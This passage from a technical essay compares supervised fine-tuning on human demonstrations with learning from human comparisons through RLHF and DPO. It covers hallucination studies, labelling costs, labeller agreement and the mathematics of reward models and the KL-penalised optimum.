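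The theorem holds only if the demonstrator's policy is among those that training can choose from. The bound can still depend on length indirectly, since imitating longer answers may require a richer set of policies, which makes |Π| larger. Nobody can usefully estimate |Π| for a large neural network, so a developer can't use the bound to predict how good a particular chatbot will be. But the bound does undermine the idea that imitation must get quadratically worse as answers get longer.

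Even where exposure bias is a problem, it is only an indirect argument for comparisons. The standard remedy in robotics is to let the policy act, record the situations it gets into, and have the demonstrator show what to do there. That brings the error back down to the order of Tε without any comparisons.

### No examples of what to avoid

SFT makes answers other than the labeller's less likely, regardless of their quality, because probabilities have to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the labeller answered a question about Australia's capital with "It is Canberra." If the model had been equally likely to reply with just "Canberra" or just "Sydney", training would lower the scores of both words as openings by the same amount, because the demonstration contains nothing to distinguish the good answer from the wrong one.

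Goldberg argues on theoretical grounds that this matters. Suppose a teacher has the powers of two in mind and shows a learner 2, 4, 8 and 16. The learner guesses that the rule is "even numbers". No further example will contradict the guess, because all the teacher's examples are even. If the learner can propose 6 and be told it is wrong, they discover the mistake immediately. (This example is not from the essay.) More generally, Goldberg says that a negligent or hostile demonstrator can mislead a learner by withholding examples, but not if the learner may ask questions and the answers are truthful.

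This argument somewhat understates what maximising likelihood can do. Suppose the teacher draws examples at random from the numbers up to 100 that fit the rule. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two, starting from 2. The chance of drawing those four examples in that order is (1/50)⁴ under "even numbers" and (1/6)⁴ under "powers of two", so the second rule makes them about 4,800 times more probable. A learner who maximises likelihood will therefore choose the right rule without seeing any negative examples. SFT benefits from the same effect, because any probability the model gives to answers nobody writes leaves less for the answers people do write.

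A few thousand demonstrations leave out almost all possible answers, so the absence of any particular answer is little evidence that people would dislike it. For instance, if the good answers in a dataset also tend to be long, the model may have no clear evidence about whether people wanted thoroughness or length. A single comparison in which a labeller prefers a short, complete answer to a padded one would be direct evidence that they wanted thoroughness.

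Demonstrations can still cover some of what a model should avoid. In one example from the Llama 2 training data, the prompt is a request for a brutal "roast" full of swearing, and the labeller wrote a polite refusal. This gives the model something to do instead of swearing at the user, but it doesn't show whether a mild joke at the user's expense would have been fine.

Learning from comparisons can also miss mistakes, because labellers can only reject those that appear in the outputs they are shown. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest InstructGPT model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspect the model accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one.

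### Facts the model does not have

The most influential argument against relying on demonstrations came from Schulman's 2023 talk. Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for turning those facts into answers. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi". If the model already contains that fact, fine-tuning teaches it to look up the fact and report it. Suppose another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo", but the film is missing from the pretraining data. The answer is correct, but the model has no basis for giving it, so fine-tuning teaches it to produce a plausible title. Conversely, if a demonstration declines to answer a question that the model could have answered, fine-tuning teaches it to withhold facts it contains.

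Labellers can't easily avoid writing demonstrations that use facts the model lacks, because they don't know which facts it has learned. The same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would learn to hallucinate more, since those answers draw on facts that the small models lack.

Goldberg's essay sets out the argument in more detail and limits it to questions that the model has to answer from memory. The argument doesn't apply to creative writing, or to tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg thinks a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may either memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to answer questions without knowing the answers.

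Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing because wrong answers get low scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so a policy that maximises the reward will abstain when p is lower. Goldberg proposes a scheme of this kind, although the numbers here are invented. SFT has no such threshold, since it raises the probability of the labeller's answer whatever p is.

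This argument only partly supports using human comparisons, because it calls for a reward that tracks the truth and comparisons provide only a rough substitute. Schulman pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better, but gives little indication of how much better or how much more accurate it is. Labellers may also lack the information to check a claim, in which case they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". Goldberg suggests replacing human comparisons with a second model that checks whether the first model's own answer means the same as a human demonstration. The human data would still be demonstrations, and only the objective and the source of the training text would change. Reinforcement learning is also not enough on its own, because a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it. Both Schulman and Goldberg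 would first use SFT to teach the phrase and then use reinforcement learning to teach when to use it.

### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To test the model's knowledge, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, which happened for 36 per cent of the questions.

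They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large training sets with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The copies took much longer to learn the unknown facts. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the copies had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and their test accuracy had suffered little. After 50 epochs they had memorised the whole training set, and their test accuracy was clearly worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for copies trained on a single kind of fact.

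| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Questions the pretrained model answered reliably, early stop | The same questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always gave the right answer | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Model sometimes gave the right answer | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After memorising a set of unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it used to answer reliably. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation described the results well:

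Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model had learned to reproduce. So if newly memorised facts made up a tenth of the training set, they lowered accuracy by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The effect also appeared on kinds of question absent from the training set, but was less than half as strong.

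This result supports Schulman and Goldberg less strongly than it seems to, because the experiment counted wrong answers to questions the model had to answer, which is slightly different from what they described. The model might have picked up a habit of guessing, or it might have lost some of the facts it had.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first repeated the experiment on newer models from the Qwen and Llama families, with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as training on the unknown facts continued. Accuracy did not fall like this when they trained only on known facts.

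Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on invented facts. Some were about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which the training data put in Greece. Others were about places with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names made the model forget real facts, and it forgot more as their number grew. After learning about Bergadena, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The random labels did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. If the forgetting came from a habit of guessing taught by SFT, both kinds should have done about the same harm, because the model had no basis for either kind of answer. The researchers conclude that interference is a main cause: the model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so learning about a new city disturbs what it has stored about others.

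That seriously weakens the guessing explanation of Gekhman and colleagues' results. It weakens the original argument less, because that argument was mainly about questions the model can't answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested for forgetting with facts the model had known well, and neither experiment gave the model any credit for admitting ignorance. The results therefore leave open whether imitation makes a model more likely to bluff when it should say "I don't know".

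The size of the effect in ordinary use is also uncertain. Meta trained Llama 2 on its demonstrations for only two epochs, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment most of the harm came much later than that. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's general-purpose examples, its accuracy on factual questions had fallen about 2.5 points by the end. They also reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points, with the same demonstrations, by penalising the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. So at least this form of the problem can be reduced without comparative judgements.

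Learning from comparisons doesn't automatically stop models from stating false facts either. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Flame* that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often makes models produce more false facts, and they trace causes to both stages. In a presentation of the work, they add that SFT on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make a model more factual. Schulman's argument predicts this second finding, because an answer rich in accurate detail is likely to contain more facts that the model lacks.

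### InstructGPT's hallucination rates

The InstructGPT study directly compared SFT and RLHF on truthfulness. Labellers marked whether each model had made things up in closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. OpenAI also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It published the results in its announcement, averaged over models of different sizes.

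| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

In closed-domain tasks, the RLHF models made things up more than twice as often as the SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues' summary compares InstructGPT's rate of 21 per cent only with GPT-3's 41 per cent, so a reader could easily conclude that the comparisons had reduced hallucination. Most of the reduction came with the demonstrations, and RLHF reversed some of it.

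This counts against the view that comparisons make models more truthful in general. It doesn't refute Schulman and Goldberg, because a summariser has all the facts it needs in the prompt, and Goldberg says that supervised training works very well for such tasks. TruthfulQA fits their argument better, because the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. There SFT did slightly worse than no fine-tuning, while RLHF nearly doubled the score. But TruthfulQA is still not an ideal test of their argument. It was built around misconceptions, not obscure facts that the model never learned, and a model can repeat a misconception even if it has the correct fact. The gain also didn't extend to the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

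It is unclear why RLHF increased invention in closed-domain tasks. The SFT model may have invented less because its answers were shorter, leaving less room for error. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues thought that the SFT model might be giving very short or degenerate replies. Another possibility is that labellers preferred fuller answers and did not check every detail against the source, so the reward model learned to favour plausible additions. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

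## What each kind of label costs

InstructGPT made up more information in closed-domain tasks after RLHF than after SFT, so comparisons do not improve every quality of a model's answers. They may still be better value for money than demonstrations if labellers can produce them much faster. That depends largely on how long labellers need to understand a task before they can judge or write an answer.

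### A backflip nobody had to perform

Comparisons have their clearest advantage on tasks that people can judge but not perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Demonstrating a backflip would require a person to control the force at each joint from moment to moment, which is much harder than judging an attempt. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practised, and the person then compared clips of the robot's latest attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

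The researchers, who knew how the system worked, judged the backflips themselves. But contractors without that knowledge judged most of the other tasks in the study after reading one or two sentences of instructions, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per comparison. The computing for the same experiment cost about $25.

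The demonstration in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) was a video of a backflip performed by a program rather than a person. To make it, the team wrote a reward function by hand, trained the program to maximise it and recorded the result.

Judgements that people make quickly can still be poor. In the Atari game Q*bert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On many of the other games, human comparisons worked about as well as a 40 per cent smaller set of simulated comparisons with no mistakes.

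Unlike the backflip, most chatbot requests are for things a person can produce, such as an acceptable email or summary. For these tasks, the advantage of comparisons has to come from speed or consistency.

### Choosing between two items or scoring each

A developer could also ask people to score each answer, say from 1 to 7. Psychologists have long had reasons to prefer asking people to choose between items. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgement, which assumes that a person's impression of an item varies around an average each time they look at it. The chance of choosing A over B then depends on how far apart the two averages are relative to this variation. If the difference between the two impressions follows a bell curve, and A's average is higher than B's by one standard deviation of that difference, people choose A about 84 per cent of the time. With enough choices,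 a researcher can work backwards and place all the items on one scale. Teachers have used the method to mark essays.

Two scores can be turned into a choice by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested such choices against direct comparisons in seven experiments with online workers, some of whom gave numbers while others compared pairs. The tasks included estimating people's ages from photographs, counting spelling mistakes, identifying piano notes and rating advertising slogans. Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in six of the seven experiments and took less time than scoring in all seven. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) re-analysed six of these datasets and found the strongest evidence of a difference between the two methods in the more subjective tasks.

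People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, one person's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's 3.65. The share of a person's scores at either extreme ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. When people compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing was faster and more consistent than rating, though with only eight participants.

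Trained professionals seem to gain less. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to judge machine translations in several ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
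|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but much of that saving probably came from not having to mark errors. Choosing raised agreement between annotators only slightly. Agreement rose more when they saw two translations together but still examined each in detail.

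Other findings also suggest caution about the difference between comparing and scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates only when they were fairly free of noise. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that a reward model trained on scores was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. This research compares two ways of judging, so it doesn't show that judging is cheaper than writing.

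### Minutes per label

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels by dividing each book into passages, summarising the passages and then summarising the summaries. They timed labellers writing demonstrations and comparing summaries, and the same trained labellers did both. They estimated that reading a passage of the original book took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary of it took 4 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes.

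A demonstration therefore takes 6.5 minutes and a single comparison takes 4, a saving of 38 per cent. The saving grows if the labeller makes several comparisons after reading the passage once. With k comparisons per passage, each takes

2.5/k + 1.5 minutes

| Comparisons per passage | Minutes per comparison | Comparisons in the time of one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
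| 3 (estimate) | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 (measured) | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Wu and colleagues typically asked for three comparisons at a time. The comparisons took less time than estimated, probably because the labellers usually compared every pair among three summaries, so they had to read only three summaries rather than the six in three unrelated pairs. The third choice can also follow from the first two, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C.

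Much of the advantage comes from comparisons sharing the reading time. Demonstrations could in principle share it too, and three summaries of one passage would then take about 4.8 minutes each. The team briefly tried this by asking labellers for summaries of different lengths, but stopped because the summaries were too similar. A model can easily produce three different summaries, but a person who has just written one finds it hard to write another that differs much.

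In 100 hours, labellers could write about 920 demonstrations or, at the measured speed, make about 3,300 comparisons. The second figure slightly overstates the advantage of comparisons, because it assumes three per passage and so covers only about 1,100 passages. With one comparison per passage, labellers would make 1,500. Three comparisons on one passage take 5.4 minutes, 17 per cent less than a demonstration. On later stages of a book, Wu and colleagues' labellers took 10 to 15 minutes for either a demonstration or a set of three comparisons. A developer in this project could therefore get one demonstration or three comparisons for roughly the same money.

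### The information in a label

Wu and colleagues also note that a comparison yields less than one bit of information, while a demonstration could yield thousands. We can reconstruct the larger figure from the length of their passage summaries, which could be up to 128 tokens, and the roughly 50,000 tokens GPT-3 chooses from. If all the tokens were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and a 128-token summary would carry about 2,000.

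The model can already predict much of the text, so suppose each token adds only 2 bits of information on average, or 256 bits for a full-length summary. In 100 hours, labellers would produce about 236,000 bits by writing demonstrations, but at most 2,900 bits by ranking summaries in groups of three, because three summaries have only six possible orders and log₂ 6 is 2.58. By this measure, an hour of demonstrations produces about 80 times as much information as an hour of comparisons.

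Wu and colleagues found that once their model had learned from about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons improved it more per hour of labour than further demonstrations did, even though each comparison provides only a single bit. That bit records which of two summaries is better, which makes it more useful than an average bit of a demonstration, because most of the bits in a summary record choices of wording that hardly affect its quality. Counting bits doesn't show how much more useful it is.

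### Ranking several answers at once

In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues extended the idea of sharing reading time by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Most information the ranking can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 bit |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 bits |
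| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits |

With 33,000 prompts, this method would produce roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. But the last column grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because many of the pairs follow from others. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs but takes far fewer than 36 separate decisions. The pairs also reflect one labeller's tastes and mistakes, so if the labeller misreads the prompt, all 36 may be wrong.

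Because of this correlation, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It began to memorise particular answers instead of learning what people preferred. An answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on that answer eight times. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together as a single item, so that the model scored each answer once and used that score in every pair containing it. This took much less computing and made the model more accurate on comparisons it had not seen.

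Longer rankings are also harder for the labeller. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites advice from psychology to offer people no more than seven options, and notes that choices become noisier as the number of options grows. InstructGPT's longest rankings had more than seven.

### How often labellers agree

A comparison provides a full bit of information only if the labeller's choice is reliable. Two labellers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50 per cent of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' work at OpenAI on Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time. On one subset of the data, they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves (73 per cent). For InstructGPT, the labellers who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and those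 in a separate group did so 77.3 per cent of the time.

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73 per cent implies that each labeller is right about 84 per cent of the time. If p is the probability that a labeller is right, each choice carries at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about which answer is better.

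| Agreement | Implied accuracy of one labeller | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 bits |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 77% | 87% | 0.44 bits |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 bits |

Real pairs differ in difficulty, and in some neither answer is better, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The first and last rows correspond to the range that Stiennon and colleagues observed. Agreement was about 85 per cent when their best labellers compared a human-written summary with one from the SFT model, and about 65 per cent when their weakest labellers compared two summaries from the same RLHF model. Part of that gap comes from the labellers and part from the difficulty of the pairs. As a model's answers improve and become harder to tell apart, a developer probably gets less information for the same wage.

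Paying several people to judge each pair makes the labels more reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent, close to the 78 per cent the simple model predicts if researchers and labellers are equally accurate. But under the same model, three labels on three different pairs carry about 1.0 bit in total, while a majority vote on one pair carries only 0.6. The team usually collected one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible. They also found that leaving out less confident judgements, or the work of labellers with poorer agreement, did not help the reward model.

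Researchers who discussed the pairs with each other agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Much of the ordinary disagreement may therefore come from oversights or different readings of the instructions, although the researchers may just have persuaded each other. Labellers who agree can also be wrong, since they can share a bias.

### When judging takes as long as doing

Suppose a labeller has to choose between 381 and 391 as the answer to 17 × 23. They need to do at least part of the multiplication, and then they could type "391" as easily as click on it. The comparison saves no effort here, and the demonstration is more useful because it also rules out every other number.

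Comparisons also take longer when labellers have to check sources. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. A demonstration, in which a labeller did the searching and wrote the answer, took about 15 minutes, and a comparison took about 10. In the full comparison procedure, the labeller rated the trustworthiness of each answer's sources, marked how well they supported each claim, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. Most of these steps were optional most of the time. The team trained only on the final verdict and included the other steps to make labellers reach it more carefully.

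Under this procedure, labellers had to decide whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, but they did not have to research whether it was true, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective. Labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, about the same as in the quicker tasks. The project collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. At the average time for each, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the comparisons about 3,590, so OpenAI used more than twice as much labour on comparisons, even though each one took less time than a demonstration.

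For a whole novel, comparing two summaries takes almost as long as writing one, because the labeller has to read the book either way. Wu and colleagues' labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and a little over one hour to summarise it. A labeller who made one comparison instead would save only about 8 per cent of that time, even if the comparison itself took no time. Someone who has read the book could compare many pairs of summaries, which would greatly reduce the reading time per comparison, but training a reward model requires comparisons from many books.

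Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by having labellers judge one passage, or one set of summaries, at a time. A whole-book summary took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. Both demonstrations and comparisons became practical to collect, so dividing up the task saved more time than the choice of label did. It also led to errors. The model, working from a single passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, summarised a request for a character's hand for a dance as a proposal of marriage. A labeller who sees only the same passage can easily miss the mistake.

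### Paying for expertise

Models now do work that takes skilled people hours, so both kinds of label have become more expensive. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on tasks that end in an office document, estimates that a person needs about three hours to produce each reference document. At $15 an hour, each document costs $45, before any fees to the company that supplies the workers.

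Work by professionals costs much more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, to measure how well language models do such work. Across 220 of the tasks, doing the job took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Judging a model's attempt took another professional from the same occupation 109 minutes and cost $86.

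These figures come from an evaluation, but they give an idea of what similar training data would cost. They are rough because the professionals reported their own working times, while software recorded the judging times. The costs are also based on the median wage for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues' experts, who averaged 14 years of experience, would probably charge more.

| Task | Time to do it | Time to judge it | Ratio |
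|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a passage of a novel | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes, or 1.8 in sets of three | 1.6, or 3.6 |
| Answer a question from web sources | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| Summarise a whole novel | Over 13 hours | Over 12 hours | About 1.1 |
| Professional work | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |

Judging work instead of producing it saves a larger share of the time for professional tasks than for summaries of whole novels, even though both are long tasks. This is probably because professionals spend most of their hours producing the spreadsheet, drawing or report, while people summarising a novel spend most of theirs reading. Comparisons can therefore be worth collecting even for long tasks.

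Comparisons also lose the advantage of cheap labour on expert tasks. Anyone can recognise a backflip, so Christiano and colleagues could have used the cheapest labour available. To judge a legal memo or a nursing plan, a developer has to hire someone who could have written one, and pay them accordingly. Each such judgement costs $86, about 12,000 times as much as a choice between two clips of a robot. A developer gets only about four expert judgements for the price of one finished piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time.

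## How comparisons become a training signal

A labeller who picks answer A over answer B doesn't write any text for the model to imitate, so developers need another way to train the model on that choice. RLHF and DPO do this differently, but both start from the same formula for how people choose.

### From choices to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

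P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model closely resembles Thurstone's law but is easier to compute, because the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds. If people choose A four times as often as B, A's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

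To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that gives a score to every possible next token, and trained it to output one number for a whole answer. The loss for each comparison is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller will choose A is 0.69. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training raises A's score and lowers B's by an amount proportional to 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the scores the other way by an amount proportional to 0.69. Surprising choices therefore change the scores most. When labellers disagree, their choices move the scores in opposite directions, and if 80 per cent choose A, these changes cancel out when A's score is ln 4,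 or about 1.39, above B's.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by dividing their labellers into five groups and training on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by labellers in the remaining group. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often, so a reward model can predict a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller's choice would.

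Liu and colleagues point out that the model assumes everyone shares one scale of quality. If half of the labellers strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the two kinds of answer get equal scores, even though no labeller considers them equally good.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Once the reward model has scored one of the policy's answers, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to make that answer more or less probable. It can't simply trace the score back through the answer to the policy's parameters, because drawing tokens at random is not a smooth operation that calculus can handle. Instead, it uses the probability of the answer as a whole. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of simple algorithms for RLHF, gives the basic update, which moves the parameters in the direction

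(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable, R is its reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.5, an answer that scores 1.2 has a weight (R − b) of 0.7 and becomes more probable. An answer that scores 0.4 has a weight of −0.1 and becomes slightly less probable. SFT uses the same gradient, but the text comes from a labeller and the weight is always 1. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's own answers and can make them less probable as well as more probable.

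The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, so a single sample gives only a noisy indication of which tokens were good. Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward, which reduces the noise. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the value function, the policy and the reward model were all the same size, and the KL penalty also required a copy of the SFT model.

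The penalty is part of the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

If training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is β ln 8, or about 1.04 when β is 0.5. The penalty's average over the policy's answers is β times KL(π‖π_SFT). Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

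*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) casts some doubt on how much the penalty helps. Its experiments used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably raise the gold score.

### The best policy under the penalty

We can work out exactly which policy earns the highest penalised reward. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

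Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by a constant, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the quantity to maximise, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

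β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

In the earlier example, a model that imitated a mixture of demonstrators answered carefully 70 per cent of the time and carelessly the other 30 per cent. Suppose people prefer the careful answer 80 per cent of the time, which makes the score difference ln 4. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of a careful answer by e^(ln 4/0.5), or 16. The odds rise from 70:30 to 1,120:30, so the model now answers carefully about 97 per cent of the time.

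| β | The odds of a careful answer rise by a factor of | Careful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 99.8% |

The 80 per cent preference for careful answers shifts the model's existing odds of giving one, by an amount that β controls, rather than setting its rate of careful answers to 80 per cent. Lowering the temperature favours whatever answers are already common, but this optimum would make even a model that was careless 70 per cent of the time careful 87 per cent of the time.

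The reference policy still matters. If the SFT model gave a good answer only once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying its odds by 16 would raise its probability only to about 1.6 per cent. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score. This is one reason developers begin with SFT, which makes reasonable answers common enough for people to choose them in comparisons.

### DPO

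Reinforcement learning only approaches this optimum, at the cost of generating and scoring many answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim for it directly. They started from the rearranged equation above, which expresses the score of an answer in terms of the policy that is optimal for that score. The equation contains Z, which nobody can calculate for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

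P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the scores come from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues call β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less probable.

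For one comparison, a DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

β w [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where w is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. The step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, w is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. As the policy comes to predict the labeller's choice, w shrinks and the step gets smaller. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the same update without w, the model's text could degenerate.

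In the careful and careless example, DPO settles at the same 97 per cent. At that point the implicit rewards are about 0.17 for the careful answer and −1.22 for the careless one, a difference of ln 4. The 80 per cent of choices that favour the careful answer each raise its probability with a weight of 0.2, and the other 20 per cent each lower it with a weight of 0.8, so the two effects cancel.

This balance depends on having several people's choices for the same pair, or for very similar pairs, but most datasets contain only one choice per pair. For an isolated pair with one label, DPO can always lower the loss by widening the gap further, so the loss has no minimum at ln 4.

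A comparison of whole answers can still affect individual tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) describes a test that introduced two errors into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When a DPO-trained model was used to calculate the implicit reward of each token, the wrong salary and position stood out, while the values of the other tokens changed little. This is a single example, but it suggests that comparisons can teach a model to treat a factual error differently from a harmless choice of words, which the SFT loss doesn't do.

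### Learning only from the better answer

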